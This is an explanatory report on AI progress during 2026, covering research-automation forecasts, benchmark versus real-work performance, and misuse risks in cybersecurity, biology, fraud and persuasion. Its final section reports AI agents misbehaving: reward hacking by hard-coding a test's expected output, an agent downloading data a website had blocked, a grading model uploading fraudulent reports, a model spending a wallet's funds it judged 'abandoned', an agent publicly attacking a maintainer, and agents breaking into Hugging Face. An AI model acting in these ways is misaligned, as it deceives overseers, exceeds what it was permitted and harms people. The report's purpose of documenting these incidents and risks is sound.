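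The paper also stresses how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If training and testing a new model always takes at least three months, no round can be shorter than that, however clever the researchers are. Progress could still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

### The case that research will hit a limit

Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, six weeks before METR published. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's position as that an explosion is not imminent. This fits Naam's other argument, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. If he is right, high scores on well-specified tasks are weak evidence of how soon AI could run a research programme.

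METR's findings are evidence that AI can speed up research without being able to run it, since a researcher who gets an experiment working in an afternoon can try more ideas. But METR measured this acceleration, too, on well-specified tasks, and is unsure how far it extends to messier work. A doubled pace in October is compatible with Naam's view that no explosion is close.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts the related objection that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Patel has argued this for a year and a half but still expects superintelligence by 2030. The disagreement is then about whether companies will supply the missing abilities soon, which a measurement of past progress cannot show.

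The most concrete objection concerns experiments. A thousand tireless researchers still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and at some point more researchers may add almost nothing. Cotra's square-root formula allows for this only mildly, because enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. A more general formula, with experiment compute fixed at 1, is

speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

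The lower ρ is, the worse labour substitutes for compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cotra's. The speed can never exceed 16 times the original when ρ is −0.25, or twice the original when ρ is −1. These values of ρ are only illustrations.

| Labour | Cotra's formula | Moderate limit (ρ = −0.25) | Strict limit (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.7× | 1.8× |
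| 100× | 10× | 5.3× | 2.0× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 8.3× | 2.0× |

Davidson replies that the recent speed-up already rules out strict limits of the kind he has seen economists endorse. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, software research must be running about two and a half to three times as fast, which is more than the last column allows. His reply is good if METR's central estimate is right. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as found across all developers, software research would need to be only about 1.6 times as fast, which even the strict limit permits with four times the labour.

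The moderate limit is harder to rule out. At 4 to 10 times the labour, where Anthropic may be now, it gives nearly the same speeds as Cotra's formula, and the two differ widely only at 100 times. Davidson accepts that compute could become the constraint at that level, and has always thought this the most plausible version of the objection. He also says some algorithms may work only in larger models, in which case software progress would slow unless training runs kept growing. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

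Kwa notes that compute triples every year rather than staying fixed, which strengthens the case for acceleration. If compute counts for 45% of research input and labour for 55%, an estimate he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, that growth alone multiplies effective input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. An eightfold increase in compute over two years, together with 3.5 times the labour, would raise it fivefold. Some of that growth only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, as it always has. Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, a pace he thinks the world is not ready to handle.

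## Does progress on tests carry over to ordinary work?

Progress on tests only partly carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers now use agents every day, but the agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tests that a computer can mark, models of the same generation complete most tasks of that length. Models still fall short on tasks that need judgement and show little sign of learning from experience, although few tests measure either ability.

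### Why a benchmark is easier than a job

The newsletter Understanding AI describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. In a typical task, a model might be given a faulty program and have to produce a version that passes a dozen tests. At work, the same problem might start with a complaint that the program has felt slow since last week. Someone has to find out which change caused it, talk to the colleague who made it, and decide whether fixing the problem is worth a day's work. People may still disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

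Automatic marking also misses things that matter to the people who use the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites one of METR's own studies, which found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would not be merged into the real project.

The choice of tasks can also make progress look faster. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, and rarely include tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade.

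The same note reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate, although expensive jobs should take engineers longer.

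### What OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

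To find out how often the agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier review the tasks researchers had given them. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. This method differs from METR's in several ways.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, built for testing | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
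| Length | Timed human attempts or expert estimates | Estimated human time |
| Success | Mostly checked by a program | Judged by an AI classifier |
| Human help | None | Allowed |

In OpenAI's figures, the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the figures overstate what the agents can do alone.

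On 18 November OpenAI followed this with a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) about the "jagged frontier", the uneven line between what AI does well and badly. Agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its models do worse on these tasks than on the easier-to-check ones in METR's original suite.

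Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November, reached a much stronger conclusion about the effect on research. The gap reflects a difference either between the companies or in how the effect was measured.

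### Are horizons at work 33 times shorter?

In November, Naam compared the companies' internal figures with what their models' benchmark scores would predict. He used OpenAI's second post and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (listed as updated on 13 October). He converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the METR time horizon it would normally imply. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times the actual one for OpenAI's model and 41 times for Google's.

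Faisal gives a real horizon of 16 minutes (adjusted) at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Multiplied by Naam's ratios, these figures imply predicted horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google.

An 80% horizon is a demanding measure, about five and a half times shorter than the 50% horizon if we use the slope of GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that its agents' 50% horizon at work is a little over two hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is a 40-hour week, that is about 18 times the horizon at work. This gap is still large, but about half the gap at 80%.

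Naam lists three objections to his comparison. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, and a factor of 33 is five doublings. To explain the whole gap, the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points, nearly as much as the record rose between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra also gives a similar ratio without using the ECI. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

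Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could explain part of a second set of ratios, in which Naam compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. But a rival's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Anthropic's models might do more useful work for a given test score, though Naam notes that the company hasn't published comparable data.

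The objection about impossible tasks has more force. Some requests at work can't succeed, because a file is missing, for instance, or because the idea was wrong. If a share q of tasks is impossible and the model completes a fraction p of the rest, its overall success rate is

(1 − q) × p

If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much this would shorten a model's horizons, again using the slope of GPT-5's curve.

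| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest for 80% overall | 80% horizon shorter by | 50% horizon shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 10% | 89% | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| 15% | 94% | 5.5× | 1.5× |
| 19% | 99% | 40× | 1.8× |
| 20% | 100% | No 80% horizon | 1.9× |

If just under a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone could produce Naam's ratio of 33, but not the results on longer tasks. A model with the predicted horizon should complete about 90% of possible tasks that take two to four hours. If 19% of tasks were impossible, it would complete about 73% of all tasks of that length, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success but only a small part of the gap at 50% success.

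Whose working time is measured may matter just as much. METR's contractors, who were new to the projects, took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff on the staff's ordinary tasks. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, an hour in its data equals several hours on METR's scale. Adjusting for the full difference would cut a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The right correction is probably smaller, because METR's benchmark tasks require little knowledge of a project, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them.

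An agent with twice the horizon also isn't necessarily twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Both companies' horizons fall within that range. If the same is true of ordinary work, a modest improvement could take the agents from a 16-minute horizon to a 30-minute one.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. The widening matters more for forecasts than the gap's present size. If horizons at work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. If they grow much more slowly, the delay will keep getting longer.

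Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. This makes more sense as a comparison with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, than with METR's trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.2 in four months, so the gap would have tripled only if OpenAI's internal horizon had shrunk, and Naam says it grew. Naam puts the horizons in *AI 2027* at 111 times OpenAI's real figure and 114 times Google's.

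Researchers may also be giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI saw researchers delegate more high-level and longer work during 2026. Of two tasks that each take a person an hour, one may be routine and the other may depend on a subtle decision. If researchers once delegated only the routine kind and now delegate both, the success rate on one-hour tasks can stay the same even as the model gets better. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would become less representative of current work over time.

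Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's chart doesn't show how long a company can leave an agent working on an ordinary task. It is much weaker evidence that progress on ordinary work is slow, because it covers only a few months, during which the mix of tasks changed.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update tested judgement more directly. In their title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

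Accounts of the evaluation-design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR itself rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both could be true, because a design might barely meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. On either account, models have improved but are not yet dependable at this task.

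These results can't show how fast judgement is improving, because METR has only a few such tasks and two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

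METR (2026) had found the same weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some of METR's hardest software tasks that no public model had solved before, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's (2026) September assessment of the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, included a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

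Judgement is hard to train and to test because it is hard to score quickly and reliably. A program can reward a model for working code within seconds, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for months, and even then experts may disagree. OpenAI's September data fit this explanation. Researchers used agents more for every type of work, but high-level planning still made up a very small share of the agents' output. That share probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out.

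### Do programmers finish sooner with AI?

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on real work without estimating the length of each task. Developers list jobs they need to do, and researchers randomly choose the ones for which AI is allowed, then compare how long the jobs take with and without it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that when METR ran such a trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. The trial used models from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

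The *Progress Report* says that data from METR's follow-up, by contrast, suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. It also says this kind of trial has become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the five jobs that AI would speed up out of the trial, only one of the six remaining jobs benefits, and the measured saving is about 8%.

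Many developers now also run several agents at once. If three agents each spend two hours on a job that a person could do in one hour, each job takes twice as long, but the developer gets three hours' worth of work done in two. METR is changing its trials and has explored other methods, including automatic analysis of coding agents' records.

### Learning on the job

New employees are often slow at first and improve as they learn how an organisation works. Epoch AI tested whether AI models improve in a similar way with EBR-bench, in which they repeatedly play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that the models learned from experience.

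A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry lessons from one attempt to the next only through text it can read, such as notes or a record of earlier games. To improve, it has to identify why it lost, write down something useful and apply it in a new situation. Short benchmark tasks rarely require this, because each attempt starts afresh, but a job that lasts for months depends on it. One board game is narrow evidence, and the result is several months old, so it may not hold for the models released in the autumn.

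Long tasks don't always require this kind of learning. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July the best model scored 56%. Rebuilding a program is unusually well suited to agents, because the original shows exactly what the copy should do. Most long projects at work have no original to copy, so people have to work out what the result should be as they go.

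## How has the risk of misuse changed?

The risk of misuse has grown most clearly in cybersecurity. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can fix them, and open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed models about half a year later. In biology, models outperform most experts on some laboratory questions, but it is still unclear how much that would help a novice make a biological weapon. AI-generated voices and text already fool most people in tests, though nobody has good figures on how much fraud and manipulation result.

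### Which hacking skills have improved

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend, such as read private files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A computer can usually check whether an exploit works, so hacking suits reinforcement learning for the same reason that mathematics and programming do.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys evidence up to December 2025, describes a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

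Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks (cyber ranges). One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-guarded network.

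Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in real attacks. An AI company reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, stepping in only for critical decisions. At that time, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish.

They also listed breaking encryption among the tasks that AI could not do, but that judgement is now out of date. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered method for attacking new encryption standards with a quantum computer. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the method poses no immediate danger. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. Tangermann (2026),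 in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, cites a New York Times report that the weaknesses affect elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messaging and banking apps. If that report is correct, defenders learned of the weaknesses first, but they now have to replace encryption in a vast number of systems.

### More recorded flaws, and more that attackers use

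Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

At a steady 1.4% share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. Two other counts suggest smaller increases. One is from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, as reported in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The other is from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Greig (2026), *Google*. The increases in the first and last rows of the right-hand column are calculated from the published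 figures.

| Source of the count | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November | More than doubled | About doubled, if the share held at 1.4% |
| Talos, year to October | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August | From 5,045 to 10,740 a month | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 (a 67% higher yearly rate) |

VulnCheck's share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, while Google found 141, so these organisations must be counting different things. But all three counts suggest that attackers are using more flaws than a year earlier. None measures how many victims there were or how much money they lost. Attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, so the exploited share of this year's flaws could still rise.

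Microsoft's updates illustrate how many more flaws are being found than exploited. Before June, the company fixed about 100 flaws a month. Its October release covered 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of them. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

Late October nevertheless brought so many critical disclosures that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain, and reads the strain as a sign that the system was working.

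### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos models to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws in them, but its staff had been able to check only about 6,000.

By early November, the public ledger of these findings listed 37,966, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticised how few had led to repairs. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after open-source software.

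The fixed flaws are therefore 0.6% of everything in the ledger, but about 4% of those that were either fixed or waiting with maintainers. The second figure is a fairer measure of how quickly maintainers respond, since they can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, but people outside those companies can't count it.

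Even so, people have become the bottleneck, because someone has to check whether each reported flaw is real, and many aren't. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

AI can also repair vulnerabilities, but not yet dependably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely succeeded. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But the result fits the wider pattern that models do best where success is easy to check. A program can confirm that an attack works much more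 easily than it can confirm that none is left.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have some advantages. They can get the strongest models first, read their own source code, and protect millions of users with a single repair. In July 2026 a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping vulnerability research more than it was helping attackers. Attackers were known to have used only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

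Defenders' main weakness is delay in installing fixes. A published fix reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. Google's analysts found in September that hackers were getting better at using AI to study fixes and attack people who had not installed them. Most of the increase in exploitation came from flaws that already had fixes, rather than from previously unknown flaws. So releasing many fixes at once can temporarily give attackers more flaws to exploit.

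The developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before users receive the update. In a controlled experiment described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who could do the same would not need to discover the vulnerabilities themselves.

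AI therefore probably favours defenders in products that update themselves within days, and attackers where updates take months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement about open-weight models. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His critic Papadatos replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

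### Why open-weight models change the picture

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. Anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

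*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until a higher-scoring open-weight model comes out. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

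The lag is longer on hacking ability alone. Barry measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

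AISI's July study put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

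| What the tests measure | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka, 3 December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, American models only (Raschka, 3 December) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking (Barry, October) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Simulated attacks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

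The risk of misuse can rise even if the lag between closed and open-weight models stays constant. If closed models make a large jump, as they did in April, open-weight models make the same jump some months later. AISI's two studies fit this pattern, since the lag stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone became much higher.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the average cost was $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is closed, and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is open. Running a private copy is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class, so at one byte per parameter it would need about three terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Criminals would have to buy or rent specialised machines, which is an obstacle for amateurs but not for an organised group.

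### Leaving hacking out of the training

Moonshot tried a safeguard that still works after release because it limits what the model learns instead of relying on refusals, which people can remove. The company removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

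The removal had a modest effect, lowering the success rate from 90.5% to 81%. That roughly halved the odds of success, from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. But Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, so the new model's odds are still almost nine times higher. Ordinary improvement in programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of that rise, and a company can't remove those skills without ruining the product. Kimi also still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, though the removal may be one reason Kimi's lag is longer in hacking than in general ability.

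Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considered it unusual for a company to describe so frankly how it had reduced a model's ability to write exploits. Nobody has shown how much it would cost to restore those skills through training, but for an attacker with the right data, it could cost much less than training a model from scratch.

### What models add to the danger from biology

The main worry about biology is that AI could give ordinary people help that used to require an expert. Unlike a search engine, a model can combine information from different documents, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

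In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. The companies had no proof that their models could help a novice make a weapon, but they could not rule it out after testing. The safeguards, which mainly filter harmful requests and answers, have improved, but researchers have still found ways around them.

The most direct test is an uplift study, which gives one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compares how well they do. Early studies found little or no effect, but one that Anthropic published in 2025 found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks standing in for parts of acquiring a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund a further study of novices but had not reported results by the end of that year.

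These studies are hard to interpret because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Instead, volunteers either do harmless tasks that require similar skills or write plans that experts grade. Success at such tasks does not show that someone could obtain restricted materials, do all the laboratory work and avoid being caught. Most studies also test one model at a time, whereas a real group could combine several tools. The studies also provide little evidence on whether AI would help trained scientists more than beginners.

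A finding of "no significant effect" can also be misleading when the study is small. Suppose a harmless laboratory project has five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. About 3% of novices would finish the project. If AI raised the chance to 60% per step, about 8% would finish, two and a half times as many. A trial would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But if AI gave no help with one essential step that almost nobody can do, nearly everyone would still fail.

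Specialised biological models add a separate risk, mostly from people who already have training. Researchers have used one to design a working virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that rated 23% of the most capable biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

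Dangerous work still requires equipment, materials and practical skill, though experts disagree about how much these requirements hinder a novice. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and disease surveillance can catch an outbreak early. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, so they matter more as open-weight models improve. The public evidence supports the view that AI has made some steps easier, but it isn't enough to estimate how much more likely an attack has become.

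### Fraud with cloned voices and fake images

AI is already convincing and cheap enough to be used for fraud. In studies collected by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, and people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of text conversation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the second result probably understates what current models can do.

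Lower costs make it worthwhile to target victims for smaller sums. If one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and each call costs $5 in labor, each success has to bring in more than $5,000 to make a profit. If software makes the same call for 5 cents, that threshold falls to $50. Criminals have used cloned voices and faces to trick executives into transferring millions and to take smaller sums from people who thought they were helping a relative.

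Fake sexual images are another serious harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. Tools that "undress" people in photographs overwhelmingly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. The images can humiliate someone even when everyone knows they are fake, so detecting them doesn't undo the harm.

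Nobody knows how much fraud AI has added. The number of incidents in public databases is rising, but these databases mostly collect news reports, and victims are often too embarrassed to come forward. Technical defences are weak. In one experiment, people recognised 10.7% of AI-made videos without warning labels and 21.6% with them. Criminals can remove many watermarks, and they can avoid filters by using open-weight image models. Checks that don't depend on spotting a fake are more reliable, such as calling a relative back on a known number or requiring two people to approve a large payment.

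### Changing people's minds

In most experiments, AI is about as persuasive as people, though rarely much more so. The table gives three results from Bengio and colleagues on how far each kind of material moved participants' opinions.

| Topic | Participants | Change with AI | Change with human material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
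| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains are slow. One study found an increase of about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain is about 1.1 points a year, much slower than the rise in hacking scores. Training a model specifically to persuade adds more, and so might the long personal relationships some users form with chatbots.

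Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found many attempts at manipulation but little evidence of success on a large scale. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or companies had flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. Writing propaganda was never the main difficulty, because propagandists still have to get people to see it, and those people also hear from friends, the propagandists' rivals and the news. These figures end in December 2025, and they are least informative about private conversations with chatbots, where there may be no competing voice and nobody to flag the content.

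## What is known about AI agents acting against people's wishes?

In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems, made an unauthorised payment and tried to deceive people. Most of the well-documented cases happened while developers were training or testing the agents. The number of known incidents has grown, but so have the number of agents and the number of people looking for misconduct. No published figures show whether a larger share of runs now involves misconduct. In the best controlled comparison, that share ranged from zero to 60%, depending on the model.

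### Four kinds of failure

An error is a failed attempt to do what someone asked, like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts. In reward hacking, an agent instead exploits a flawed test. For example, if the test wrongly expects a program to return 48 instead of 47, the agent can write code that returns 48 for that one input. Reward hacking also inflates time horizons.

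Over-persistence means carrying on past a limit that should have stopped the agent. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in June an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Deception means giving someone a false picture of what happened. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

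More capable models make fewer errors, but the other three failures can get worse because these models find more flaws in their tests and get past more obstacles. The failures also overlap. Another OpenAI model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, came across a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to pay for something it needed. In its written reasoning, it first asked whether it had permission. It then argued that anyone could steal the money because the wallet's details were public, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

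### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

An agent can change a file, send a message or publish code before anyone reads its reasoning, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer. Anthropic describes a case from real use in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

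Longer runs also give an agent more chances to overstep its limits. If an agent does so once in 10,000 actions on average, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% in a run of 100 actions and 63% in a run of 10,000. The chance is also 63% that at least one of 100 such agents oversteps when each takes 100 actions.

This calculation treats every action as independent, but one mistake can lead to others. Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The model then bases its later work on any wrong assumption in that summary. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions.

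### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases on a page it set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The earliest dates from January, and most are from May or June. OpenAI often found out late. That week it added four cases from June, three of which it had learned about only in August or September.

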